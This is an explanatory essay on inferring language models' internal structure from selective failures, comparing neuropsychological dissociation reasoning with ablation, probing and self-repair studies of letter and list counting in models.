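# Inferring the internal structure of language models from selective failures

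## Selective failure and the reasoning built on it

Neuropsychologists learn how the mind is organised by studying people whose brain injuries have left them unable to do one thing but still able to do another. For example, a patient who cannot repeat three digits but learns lists of words at a normal rate provides some evidence about how human memory divides into parts. Researchers now apply the same kind of inference to large language models, which also fail at some tasks while doing well at others that look no harder. They hope the pattern of failures reveals something about the models' internal parts.

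The best-known example concerns spelling. For some years, models that could write a competent essay said that "strawberry" contains two r's. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, note that even the largest models made this mistake, and that many later ones answer this question correctly but still fail on small variants of it. Small models do much worse. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families counted letters with close to 33% accuracy, which is what random guessing would give. The Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" to almost everything, while the LLaMA models spread their answers nearly evenly over the possible counts.

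A model that writes good essays but miscounts letters shows a selective failure, meaning that it does poorly on one task and well on a comparable one. (Whether writing an essay is comparable to counting letters is debatable.) The model may have a part for prose and lack one for letters. But it might also never receive the letters, or count them correctly and then give a different answer, or counting might be hard for it in the way that long division is hard for people. Neuropsychologists have studied the equivalent problem in patients for decades, so their vocabulary is the natural place to start.

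### Dissociation and double dissociation

A dissociation is a case in which one subject is impaired on one task and spared on another. On its own it is weak evidence for two separate mechanisms, because damage may impair the harder task first. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), traces this worry to the psychologist Karl Lashley's work on rats. Lashley reported in 1930 that rats had serious trouble with a complex maze after losing more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage fell, while a simpler maze habit survived the loss of as much as 50%. Explaining this result doesn't require separate brain areas for complex and simple mazes.

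Damage to the temporal lobes makes subjects bad at telling things apart by sight but leaves them able to do so by touch. The temporal lobes may serve vision and not touch, or they may serve both, with vision more vulnerable to damage. To choose between these explanations, Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed in 1955 looking for a second case with the opposite pattern, and called the combination a double dissociation. Patient A performs normally on a touch task and poorly on a vision task, while patient B, whose lesion is at a different site, shows the reverse. Patient B's trouble with touch is evidence against the idea that touch is simply less vulnerable to damage. Patient B's intact vision suggests that vision does not depend on the area damaged in patient B.

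Teuber required different lesion sites because he was asking which brain regions do what. From the 1960s on, cognitive neuropsychologists were asking about the mind instead, and they dropped the requirement. For them, a double dissociation needs only two subjects, or two lesions, with opposite patterns of impairment and sparing on the same two tasks. They conclude from it that processing has separate components, wherever in the brain these lie.

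Teuber overstated the case when he described a double dissociation as "what is needed for conclusive proof". Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that the conclusion does not follow logically. Davies argues that it doesn't have to, because neuropsychologists, like other scientists, infer the best available explanation of their evidence. A double dissociation matters because it can shift support from one theory to another. How much support shifts depends on which theories are competing, as the most famous pair of cases in the field illustrates.

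### HM, KF and the route to long-term memory

In September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from HM, a young man with severe epilepsy. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes the result. HM's IQ was 112, up from 104 before the operation, and his early memories seemed vivid and intact, but he could not retain new events. Half an hour after eating lunch in front of Brenda Milner, he could not name any of the food or remember having eaten. Ten months after his family moved house, he had still not learned the new address. On a test of learning word pairs, he scored zero for the hard pairs and did not improve with practice. Yet he and the other patients in the series with severe memory loss could remember a three-figure number for several minutes if nobody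 interrupted them. In later testing, HM's digit span, the longest string of digits a person can repeat back, was six forwards and five backwards.

KF had the opposite trouble after a motorcycle accident damaged the left parietal lobe. In *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory*, Warrington and Shallice (1969) read out strings of digits for KF to repeat. KF got all 20 single digits right, but only 12 of 20 pairs, 6 of 20 triples and 1 of 20 strings of four. Yet KF learned a list of ten words in seven trials, compared with an average of nine for healthy people, and could still recall seven of the words two months later. On a word-pair test, KF scored 14.5, close to the average of 15.72 for people in their twenties.

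Before attributing KF's errors to memory, Warrington and Shallice tested whether KF had trouble hearing the digits or saying them. To test hearing, they read out lists at one item per second and asked KF to tap at every occurrence of a chosen digit. KF caught all 20 occurrences and tapped wrongly once in 60 chances. To test speech, they let KF point to printed numbers instead of speaking, and performance was no better. These results left a fault in the memory store as the remaining explanation.

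Memory theory at the time could not account for such a patient. Baddeley (2021), in *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, describes its standard form, the "modal model" that Atkinson and Shiffrin presented in 1968. In this model, information passes from the senses into a short-term store, and from there into long-term memory. The short-term store is also the workspace for conscious control, such as rehearsing material and choosing a strategy. HM fits the model well enough, since long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs plus something else, which the operation removed. KF does not fit, because if every new memory has to pass through the short-term store, a store that reliably holds only one item should severely impair learning. Davies recounts that when Elizabeth Warrington first described KF's pattern to Tim Shallice, he replied that it was "theoretically impossible".

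The modal model allows a dissociation in one direction only, and KF showed the opposite one. HM's case rules out explaining KF's deficit by saying that repeating digits is simply the more fragile of two tasks that use one memory system, because HM had kept that ability and lost the other. The best explanation of both cases is that new material can reach long-term memory by a route that bypasses the store KF had lost. Martin (1993), in *Short-term memory and sentence processing*, notes that the two cases agreed with the modal model's claim that there are two stores but undermined its claim about the route between them.

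Baddeley and Hitch (1974) called the work on KF "the most devastating evidence" against treating the short-term store as a general workspace for thought. They tried to imitate the deficit in students, because patients like KF were rare. The students had to repeat strings of up to eight digits while solving reasoning problems. With eight digits they took about 50% longer, but their error rate stayed around 5%. Baddeley and Hitch replaced the single store with an attentional controller and two buffers, one for verbal and one for visual material.

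The phrase "spared long-term memory" later proved too broad. Baddeley describes PV, a patient with much the same deficit as KF, who learned pairs of familiar words at a normal rate but had learned none of eight Russian words by the time every healthy participant knew them all. The spared ability in KF and PV was learning new combinations of words they already knew. A dissociation supports conclusions about the tasks tested, but it is easy to generalize wrongly from those tasks to a whole faculty such as long-term memory.

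Some psychologists still doubt that these patients have a damaged store. They object that the cases are few (a review of the literature from 1969 to 2015 found 20) and that subtle language problems might explain the poor repetition. Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues (2025) responded in *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients* with a study of nine patients, the largest such group to date. The nine repeated 24 of 60 digit lists on average, compared with 55 for healthy people, but each named at least 18 of 20 pictures. A tenth patient, HS, named only 10 pictures but repeated 39 lists. These results make a general language problem a poor explanation of the nine patients' repetition. The evidence for the reverse pattern is weaker, because HS was also well below normal on digits and did not differ reliably from the best of the nine. *The phonological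 store of working memory* raises a separate objection, that the patients perform much like healthy people who have to keep saying an irrelevant word aloud and so cannot rehearse. On that view, the patients may lack rehearsal without having a damaged store. After more than fifty years, the dissociation is better supported than any particular explanation of it.

### What is inside a language model

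Applying this reasoning to a language model requires some idea of its parts. A model receives text as a sequence of tokens, units that are often several letters long. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that computers need numbers, and that developers don't simply number whole words because no list of words is ever complete. Most developers instead use byte-pair encoding, which starts from very small units and repeatedly merges the pairs that occur together most often. Common strings end up as single tokens, while rarer ones stay in pieces.

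GPT-4's tokenizer, for instance, splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". A capital letter, a leading space or a bracket can change the split. Rabe and colleagues count 22 distinct tokens across their list of such variants, all of which a model has to associate with the same spelling.

The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a long list of numbers learned in training (1,536 in the largest model Rabe and colleagues trained). In a standard model, the embedding for "berry" does not spell out b, e, r, r, y, so any knowledge of the letters has to come from training.

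From there the computation runs through a stack of layers. Each token position has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream, which begins as the embedding. Every layer reads from the stream and adds something back. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions, so that the stream at "berry" can pick up something from "str". A small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms what is at each position separately. Leaving out some normalisation steps and the encoding of word order, the stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

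$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is what the attention heads add and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what the MLP adds. After the last layer the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. To answer the strawberry question, a model has to get from tokens to their letters, combine the results across positions, and end with a higher logit for "3" than for "2".

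The terms for studying all this are fairly simple. A mechanism is a set of components and their interactions that produces a given behaviour. Researchers who look for mechanisms inside networks call their field mechanistic interpretability, and four of its terms matter here:

- A *lesion*, or ablation, means switching off or replacing part of a model to see what changes.
- A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property, such as whether a token contains an r, from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes for a given input). A successful probe shows that the information is present. The model may still make no use of it.
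- *Activation patching* means copying an internal activation from one run into another to test its causal effect. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, give the example of saving an activation while the model completes "The capital of France is" and inserting it while the model completes the same sentence about Germany. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, the output depends on information in that activation.
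- A *circuit* is a small subgraph of a model, made up of some of its components and the connections between them, that reproduces most of the model's behaviour on a task when the rest is ablated.

### Failures found and failures made

HM and KF had each lost an ability, but a language model that miscounts letters may never have been able to count them. Its failure may be more like a gap in someone's schooling, or the ordinary limit that stops most people repeating fifteen digits, than an injury. Warrington and Shallice could also compare KF with healthy people of a similar age, and it is not clear what the equivalent comparison group would be for a given model.

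Failures that researchers produce with a lesion are much closer to the clinical case, and in some respects better. The researcher can compare the same model before and after the lesion, knows exactly which component is gone, and can put it back and remove another. Teuber's condition about different sites also applies literally. An intact model has no lesion site, so two intact models with opposite failures could meet only the later, cognitive definition.

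Both kinds of inference rely on assumptions that neuropsychologists make about people. One is subtractivity, which holds that damage removes components without adding new ones, so the rest works as before. Another is universality, which holds that all normal subjects share the same functional architecture. Millière and Buckner discuss a further complication with lesions in networks. A single artificial neuron often helps represent several unrelated things, so removing it can disturb several abilities at once, and the damage may not correspond to any one function.

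### What a selective failure might mean

Suppose a model writes well but counts letters badly. We could draw at least six conclusions about it, and more than one could be true.

- *Missing input information.* The model does not receive what the task requires. The tokenization account, which holds that spelling failures arise because the model receives tokens and not letters, is the usual version. Taken strictly it is too strong. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that the number of times a letter occurs in a text is the sum of its occurrences in the tokens, provided the tokens join up to give the text exactly. For "strawberry" that is 1 for "str", 0 for "aw" and 2 for "berry". A model that had learned a table of letter counts for its tokens could add them up without ever receiving a single letter. Whether a particular model has learned such a table is an empirical matter.

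- *A missing mechanism.* The information about letters is available inside the model, but no set of components does the counting. A model that answers "1" to everything behaves as one would expect on this view. Unfortunately it also behaves as one would expect on several of the others.

- *A mechanism that is present but unused.* The model has components that can count letters, and the question as worded does not engage them. Linguists separate competence from performance for similar reasons, since a tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. Millière and Buckner suggest that the same allowance may be due to language models, whose errors do not always show that an ability is absent. If a different wording reliably produced the right count, that would favour this conclusion over a missing mechanism.

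- *An answer lost at the output.* The correct count exists somewhere in the middle layers, and later layers favour a different answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* takes its title from this pattern. Warrington and Shallice were testing for something similar when they let KF point instead of speak, but they had no way of reading the digits directly out of KF's brain. With a model, a probe can at least attempt it.

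- *Two separable mechanisms.* The model has a mechanism for each task, and each can be disrupted without disrupting the other. This is the conclusion neuropsychologists usually wanted from a double dissociation, and it asks the most of the evidence. One model failing one task does not come close to establishing it.

- *Mere difficulty.* Both tasks draw on the same system and one demands more of it, in which case the dissociation is what Shallice called a resource artefact. Shallice's example was a patient who can read common words and not rare ones, where nobody would propose a separate system for each. *CharBench* (2025), a benchmark of letter-counting and letter-position tasks, gives some reason to take this seriously for language models. Counting accuracy there was strongly correlated with how many times the letter occurred in the word, and only weakly with how the tokenizer had split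 it.

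## Checking whether the method's assumptions hold for language models

Inferring the parts of a normal mind from a patient's failures requires assumptions about minds and about damage. Alfonso Caramazza set these out in the 1980s, and Max Coltheart restated them in 2001. Davies lists three, the last two of which appeared earlier.

- *Modularity.* The normal cognitive system consists of somewhat independent components, as a stereo system does. They need not be innate or sealed off from the rest of the mind, which are features of the philosopher Jerry Fodor's stricter notion of a module.
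- *Subtractivity*, which Caramazza called transparency. Damage removes components and adds none. A patient who finds a workaround using intact components doesn't violate this.
- *Universality.* Normal subjects share one functional architecture. A component may work better in some people than in others, but lacking one altogether counts as abnormal.

Psychologists mostly take a pragmatic view of these assumptions. According to *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology* (Fischer-Baum and Campana, 2017), the best support for the assumptions is that other methods have confirmed many of the conclusions that depend on them. Research on language models is too new to have a record like that, so it makes sense to test the assumptions directly.

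### Modularity

Language models seem to be partly modular. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model affected only a few later layers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested four models on judging statements true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each model accounted for more than half of its preference for the correct verdict. Llama-3-8B had one such neuron, and setting it to the value it takes for the opposite statement reduced the preference by 53%.

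This does not yet amount to a separate part for each task. The rest of the verdict comes from elsewhere, and a neuron that matters for true/false judgements may matter for other things too. Fischer-Baum and Campana split the assumption in two. Functional modularity means that there are components, and anatomical modularity means that local damage can affect one component without affecting the others. A model could have the first without the second if its components share neurons. McGrath and colleagues worked with whole layers because they lacked a better unit, and thought that layers were probably too coarse. So if a lesion fails to separate two tasks, the tasks may share a mechanism, or the researcher may have damaged the wrong place.

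### A model that never learned to spell

Subtractivity is an assumption about the effects of damage, but an intact model that never learned to count letters hasn't been damaged. A closer human comparison is a developmental disorder, such as dyslexia in a child with no brain injury. Psychologists disagree about whether the reasoning they use for brain injuries also applies to developmental disorders.

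Some of the evidence looks like a classic double dissociation. Children with specific language impairment seem to have particular trouble with regular English past tenses such as "walked", while children with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, seem to have particular trouble with exceptions such as "went". The psychologist Steven Pinker called this a "genetic double dissociation" and took it as evidence for two mechanisms, one that applies the rule and one that memorises exceptions.

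Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, objected that this argument needs an extra assumption, residual normality, which is that when one component fails to develop, the rest of the system develops as it otherwise would have. The equivalent assumption is plausible for an adult with a brain injury, because the rest of the system had developed before the injury. In a child, the other components develop alongside the faulty one and may compensate for it or develop abnormally because of it. In their simulations with small neural networks, damage before training could have very different effects from damage after it.

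Their example from real patients is face recognition in Williams syndrome. People with the syndrome are poor at spatial tasks but scored in the normal range on standard face tests, which some researchers took to mean that their face processing had developed normally. Broken down by item, their scores were higher for faces they could identify from a single feature than for faces that required taking in the whole arrangement of features. The comparison group showed no such difference, so people with Williams syndrome were reaching normal scores by processing faces in an abnormal way.

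Models can do this too. In a list-counting study described below, Gemma 2 9B tended to give the same mid-sized number for all the longer lists, so it got some lengths right by accident. Someone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that it had counted those lists.

Nancy Ewald Jackson and Coltheart had defended the older approach by distinguishing two kinds of cause. The distal cause is what made the system faulty, such as a stroke or a gene. The proximal cause is "what is wrong with the cognitive system right now". A child and a stroke patient who both struggle to read invented words may have the same proximal cause, a fault in the route from letters to sounds. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith reply that this diagnosis is shorthand for "this route is faulty and the others are normal", and that the claim about the other routes needs its own evidence.

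Jackson and Coltheart's defence seems to work better for language models than for children, because researchers often ask how one particular model does a task now, and they can answer that without describing a normal model. But the reply to this defence is still partly right, since a model that writes well and can't spell may not write in the same way as a model that can do both. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith also raise the possibility that any system that isn't quite good enough will fail on the hard parts of a problem before the easy ones. Developmental and acquired deficits would then look alike for reasons unrelated to components. *Commentary on Thomas*, a reply to their article, goes further and denies that contrasting deficits in general justify inferring modules.

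### Self-repair after a lesion

Ablation is closer to the adult case. The model's weights stay fixed during the experiment, so it can't develop new mechanisms, and that part of subtractivity holds almost by definition. Further training after the ablation removes that guarantee. Subtractivity also implies that the rest of the model works as before, which is harder to satisfy. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, called this the locality assumption and criticised it as applied to people. It often fails in language models because later layers partly make up for what the ablation removed, an effect called self-repair.

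McGrath and colleagues noticed self-repair when two measures of a layer's importance disagreed. A layer's direct effect is what it adds to the logit of the model's top answer with everything else fixed. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer, replacing its output with its output from a different prompt, and let later layers respond. The total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller. After they ablated attention layer 18, for instance, layer 20 contributed more than usual, and some late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. At middle layers, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that self-repair also occurs for many individual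 attention heads, though it is imperfect.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. Its main example is GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads are largely responsible for writing "Mary". Removing all three changes the margin of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

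A clinician would probably score an 11% drop as a spared ability. But a model can keep performing a task after losing the heads that normally perform it, so Teuber's inference from an intact ability to an uninvolved brain area is unsafe here. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports a more extreme case from a sorting task, where ablating components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1% each and ablating them together lowered it by 43.8%.

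Backups are hard to find in advance. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring individual components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They instead ablate each candidate with and without the main heads in place, and rank candidates by how much their effect grows when the main heads are removed. A known backup then outranks a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model.

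Self-repair also varies with the size of the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, use the same kind of sentence and split the harm to the margin into parts:

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

Here $D$ is the direct contribution that the lesion removes, and $H$ is how far the margin actually falls. $R$ is the relief from heads that normally suppress the answer and now suppress it less, $B$ is the extra contribution from all other components, and $N$ is a usually small correction for the final normalisation step. When they ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the repair was 0.97 logits, of which $R$ accounted for 0.32 and $B$ for 0.51.

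They then compared six Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same data in the same order, at an equal deficit of $D = 0.5$. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered fully and ended slightly above its undamaged margin. The largest, with 12 billion, still lost about 0.38. Much of the difference comes from suppression, which normally lowers the answer by 1.1 logits in the small model and only 0.2 in the large one, so the small model can recover more when suppression is released. Equal lesions in two models could therefore look like a spared ability in one and an impaired ability in the other, even if both do the task the same way.

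Ahmad and colleagues argue that none of this is really a response to damage. They varied the signal $\lambda$ in a model's key true/false neurons from $+1$ (normal) through $0$ (no information about truth) to $-1$ (the value for the opposite statement), and measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the verdict. If backups switched on only after damage, the contribution should stay flat for a while and then rise. Instead it was close to a straight line,

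$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ always opposes the key neurons' signal, so removing that signal also removes the opposition. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Seven of the ten testable heads in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit fitted the same account. Apart from these heads, the evidence comes from one task and from components chosen because their effects on words were easy to interpret, so this account may not explain every case of self-repair.

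If Fischer-Baum and Campana are right, subtractivity holds up fairly well. They describe four things that can happen to a function after a stroke. The patient may lose it, another region may take it over with no harm to its own job, another region may take it over and get worse at its own job, or the brain may develop a new way of doing the task. Only the last clearly violates subtractivity. They also note that some apparent recovery may come from a weaker route that existed before the stroke. Some patients who lose the usual left-hemisphere reading area can still read a little, perhaps using the right hemisphere, and a second stroke there can take away what they had recovered. Ablating a model's main heads and their backups together is a deliberate version of much the same test.

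### Seven models that miscount lists

Universality is less well supported. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) tested it with a simple task in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*. They gave seven chat models bracketed lists and asked how many items each list contained. The lists had 3 to 15 items and came in five kinds: common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words from several languages, and random strings. Every model received the same 1,300 prompts, 20 for each combination of length and kind. If all the models failed for one reason, such as tokenization or attention spread too thinly over a long list, their wrong answers should look broadly alike.

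They didn't. The even–odd gap in the table is accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items minus accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15. The last column comes from a separate set of 520 common-word lists.

| Model | Even–odd gap | Typical error | True count readable by probe when the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +0.40 | nearby even number | 85% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | +0.39 | nearby even number | 93% |
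| Qwen 2.5 14B | +0.36 | nearby even number | 89% |
| Gemma 2 27B | +0.24 | nearby even number | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +0.10 | weaker form of the same | 86% |
| OLMo 2 32B | +0.05 (may be zero) | one of a few mid-sized numbers | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.24 | too low | 96% |

Qwen 32B counted every list of ten common words correctly but only 5% of lists of eleven, for which it usually answered "12". The models' errors were distinctive enough that a classifier given 40 wrong answers from one model could identify it 93% of the time. Tokenization does not obviously explain the errors, since all seven models did better on random strings than on common words, even though the longest random lists took about four times as many tokens. The random strings were also easier to tell apart, which may have helped.

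The probe results suggest that the model's activations usually contain the count, but that it is lost before the model answers. With shuffled labels, the probe was right only about 7% of the time. A probe trained to read the model's own wrong answer from the same activations was right 40% to 76% of the time. Still, the model doesn't necessarily use a count that a probe can read. On Qwen 32B, a probe trained on lists of up to ten items got every longer list wrong, so it had not found a general tally. Asking the three tested models to enumerate the items before answering raised their accuracy to at least 97%, which is better evidence that they have the ability to count.

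Ait Hou and colleagues then tested whether the same repair would work on models that make the same odd-to-even error. They multiplied the output of one late MLP by −0.5, choosing the layer that worked best on half of a model's odd-length failures and testing it on the other half. This repaired 20% of failures in Qwen 32B and 25% in Qwen 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 27B. Even in Qwen 32B, it broke 182 answers while fixing 84.

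Many processes can produce the same wrong count. One model might answer "12" for eleven items because a late layer favours familiar even numbers, and another because it tallies items in pairs and rounds up. The failed transfer is consistent with Qwen and Gemma going wrong in different ways, but it doesn't prove that they do. Gemma might spread the same process over several layers, so that changing one layer isn't enough to correct it. Adding a correction to the residual stream did affect all three models, but it cut Gemma's accuracy from 100% to 35% on a sample of lists it had previously counted correctly. The researchers also couldn't predict where the MLP change would work. They expected almost no benefit on a new model, Mistral Small, but the change repaired 28% of failures.

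All this makes it risky to pool models. Caramazza argued against averaging brain-injured patients because nobody can assume their damage is identical, and without this assumption the group average is meaningless. The average of the seven gaps above is about +0.19, which would suggest that language models in general have moderate difficulty with odd numbers, but this is false of Llama 70B and unproven for OLMo. Grouping models by family reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, as the two Gemma models show. Even a single model's results can change during training. On common words, Qwen 32B had a gap of 0.47 before instruction tuning (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) and 0.77 after it.

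### What researchers can do with models and not with patients

Language models are very easy to experiment on, which partly makes up for this. McGrath and colleagues point out that a researcher knows a network's causal structure, including every parameter, can read all its variables at once, and can run long chains of interventions quickly. However, most of those parameters have no obvious meaning.

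A researcher can undo a lesion in a language model and make another, whereas HM had a single, irreversible operation. Both halves of a double dissociation can therefore come from one model. The researcher then doesn't need to assume universality, the idea that all subjects share the same architecture, because copies of one model share it by construction. That assumption is necessary only for generalising to other models.

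Saved checkpoints also help with the developmental problem, because they are complete copies of a model from different stages of its training. Psychologists studying dyslexia have nothing like this for a child's reading system. Gupta and colleagues looked at four Pythia models at several stages of training and found that suppression broadly rose and fell with how far the middle layers favoured the answer beyond its final margin. Suppression may exist to correct this overshoot, but they only observed training and didn't change it, so the finding doesn't establish the cause.

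### What to check before starting

A few questions are worth settling before running any tests.

1. Is the conclusion about one model or about models in general? For one model, record the exact checkpoint and prompt format. For models in general, test several families and score each model separately, keeping the wrong answers as well as the accuracy.
2. Did the model ever have the missing ability? Earlier checkpoints may show it, and so may a different prompt. If it never did, the good performance on the other task needs an item-by-item look before anyone calls it normal.
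3. After a lesion, how much did the component contribute directly, and how much did the output lose? If the second number is much smaller, look for backups and ablate those too before calling the task spared.
4. Are lesions in different models the same size? Ten heads may carry far more of a task in one model than in another, so it is better to match the contribution removed than the number of heads.
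5. Did the researcher choose the component and measure its effect on the same failures? In Ait Hou and colleagues' first trials, on eight failures per model, the MLP change seemed to repair six of eight in Qwen 32B and about 69% in Gemma 27B. The larger test, with separate failures for choosing and measuring, cut those figures to 20% and 5.5%.

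## Showing that a failure is selective

Essay writing and letter counting differ in too many ways for a performance gap between them to show much about a model's components. A researcher needs two tasks that differ in their use of the suspected component and in as little else as possible. The researcher also has to rule out a few more ordinary explanations for the gap.

### Choosing the two tasks

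Suppose the suspected component is the one that recovers letters from tokens. A reasonable control for "How many times does r occur in strawberry?" is "How many times does cat occur in this list?", followed by ten short words. Both tasks require counting and have a one-digit answer. If the answers 1, 2 and 3 are equally common in each task, guessing gives 33% accuracy on both. The words in the two tasks should also be about equally common in ordinary text. Length is harder to match, because "strawberry" has ten letters but only three GPT-4 tokens. One solution is to use lists of three words as well as lists of ten, and check whether the accuracy gap between counting letters and counting words appears with both.

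Balancing the answers is also difficult, because it can make them predictable from word length. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) built a letter-counting set for testing probes on 16 models. They compared each probe with a word-only floor, the best accuracy that simple predictors could reach from facts such as the word's length. Their first set spread the answers over the possible counts. Long words therefore tended to have high counts, since only a fairly long word can contain the same letter three times. Length alone predicted the answer 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always giving the most common answer.

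They then balanced the answers within each word length, and the floor was still 61%. About half of the questions with the answer "3" asked about the letter e, so the queried letter was a strong clue to the answer. The number of repeated letters was also a clue, since a word without any can only have a count of one. The final version used only words with exactly two repeated letters, and drew the queried letter evenly from those that occurred at every count. Length, repetition and the queried letter then no longer predicted the answer, and the floor fell to 40%. Probes beat the floor in 14 of the 16 models, up from 2 with the first set. A language model answering the questions could use the same shortcuts as a probe, so behavioural tests need the same precautions.

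### Floors and ceilings

Two tasks can also look different because scores on one of them are already at the minimum or maximum. Rabe and colleagues compared an ordinary model with one whose embeddings included the spelling of each token. The extra information raised letter-counting accuracy from 13% to 27%, but both models scored 0% at writing words backwards. Both usually wrote the word forwards, which earned no credit, so one model could have been better at identifying the letters without scoring higher. The results therefore don't show that the spelling information helps with counting but not with reversal.

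Ceilings cause the same problem. When Acharya and colleagues asked models for the last letter of a word, a probe beat the model's own answers by 42 percentage points in the smallest models and by 1 point in the largest. The probe was at 99% to 100% in the largest models, so the gap had to close as the models' answers improved. The smaller gap therefore doesn't by itself show that larger models are better at expressing what they encode. The trend was no longer statistically reliable when they measured accuracy in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale, going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4, and going from 98% to 99% adds 0.7.

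A gap that exists on only one of these scales is weak evidence. It is usually better to change the items, by using longer lists or easier words, until both scores are in the middle of the range.

### Demands of the test format

Children sometimes fail a test because they don't understand the question or can't hold all of it in mind. Developmental psychologists call such obstacles auxiliary task demands because they are unrelated to the ability the test is supposed to measure. Turning an arithmetic problem into a story about apples changes its task demands, which is different from making the arithmetic more difficult by using larger numbers.

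In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether these demands hurt weaker models more. They gave the same problems in two formats to 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For number patterns and trick questions, the model had to either write the answer or only give the right option a higher probability than the alternatives. For predicting words and judging grammar, they either asked the model an explicit question or read the answer from the probabilities it assigned to the text.

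Models generally did better in the less demanding format, but its advantage mostly shrank as they got larger. The interaction between format and size was statistically significant for everything except the trick questions, though the Pythia model family showed little change. One 7-billion-parameter model, tested at ten points in its training, similarly showed an ability earlier in the less demanding format.

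A small model might seem to have a selective failure just because one task was written as a question and the other as a sentence to complete. Recent work suggests that this is easy to overlook. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) notes that researchers usually test either how models produce language or how they judge it, and rarely compare the two directly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that human participants often get instructions and practice trials that models don't.

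The effect can also work against large models. Acharya and colleagues found that, without worked examples in the prompt, the larger models tended to continue the sentence instead of answering, so the researchers gave the models three examples before scoring their answers.

*XCOMPS* (2025) ranks explicit questions as closest to measuring performance and probes as closest to measuring competence, with probability comparisons in between. This seems to overrate probes, which can detect information that the model never uses. Running both tasks in two formats is probably enough to show that a failure is selective. If a model is worse at counting letters than words both when it writes the number and when it chooses from three options, the format is unlikely to be the cause.

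### Default answers

Suppose a test has 100 words, of which 80 contain the queried letter once, 15 twice and 5 three times. A model that always outputs "1" scores 80%, and so does a model that counts the letter but makes an error on one word in five, whatever the count. On a set with 33 words for each count, the first model would score 33%, while the second would still score about 80%.

| Model | 80 ones, 15 twos, 5 threes | 33 of each |
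|---|---|---|
| Always answers "1" | 80% | 33% |
| Counts correctly four times in five | 80% | about 80% |

Someone comparing letter counting on the first set with a balanced task could wrongly conclude that the always-"1" model has a spared ability to count letters. This is one reason *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* balanced its questions across the three counts, which exposed the models that answered "1" to nearly everything.

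Balancing the counts across the whole set may not be enough. In the same work, the Qwen and Gemma models did worse at counting vowels than consonants, which could look like a selective failure for vowels. But questions about vowels may have had higher answers, as questions about the letter e did in Acharya and colleagues' set, and a model that tends to answer "1" would then miss more of them. The LLaMA models, which didn't tend towards any one answer, did about equally badly on both. Ruling out this explanation requires balancing the counts separately for vowels and for consonants.

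The list-counting study by Ait Hou and colleagues has a similar example in Gemma 2 9B, which gave much the same number for all the longer lists. Its usual wrong answers were "11" and "12". Always answering "11" for lists of 10 to 15 items would be right for about a third of the odd-length lists and none of the even-length ones, a gap of 33 percentage points. Repeated answers could therefore explain why the model was 30 points less accurate on even-length lists of common words than on odd-length ones, without any specific problem with even numbers.

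Models also have default answers outside counting. When *Failure to Mix* (2025) asked models to give two possible answers at specified frequencies, all but one favoured "1" over "0". Qwen 3, the exception, strongly preferred whichever option came first. Changing the order of the options exposes this second bias. For counting, the simplest check is a table with correct answers as rows and the model's answers as columns, where a default appears as one column with too many entries.

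### Famous items

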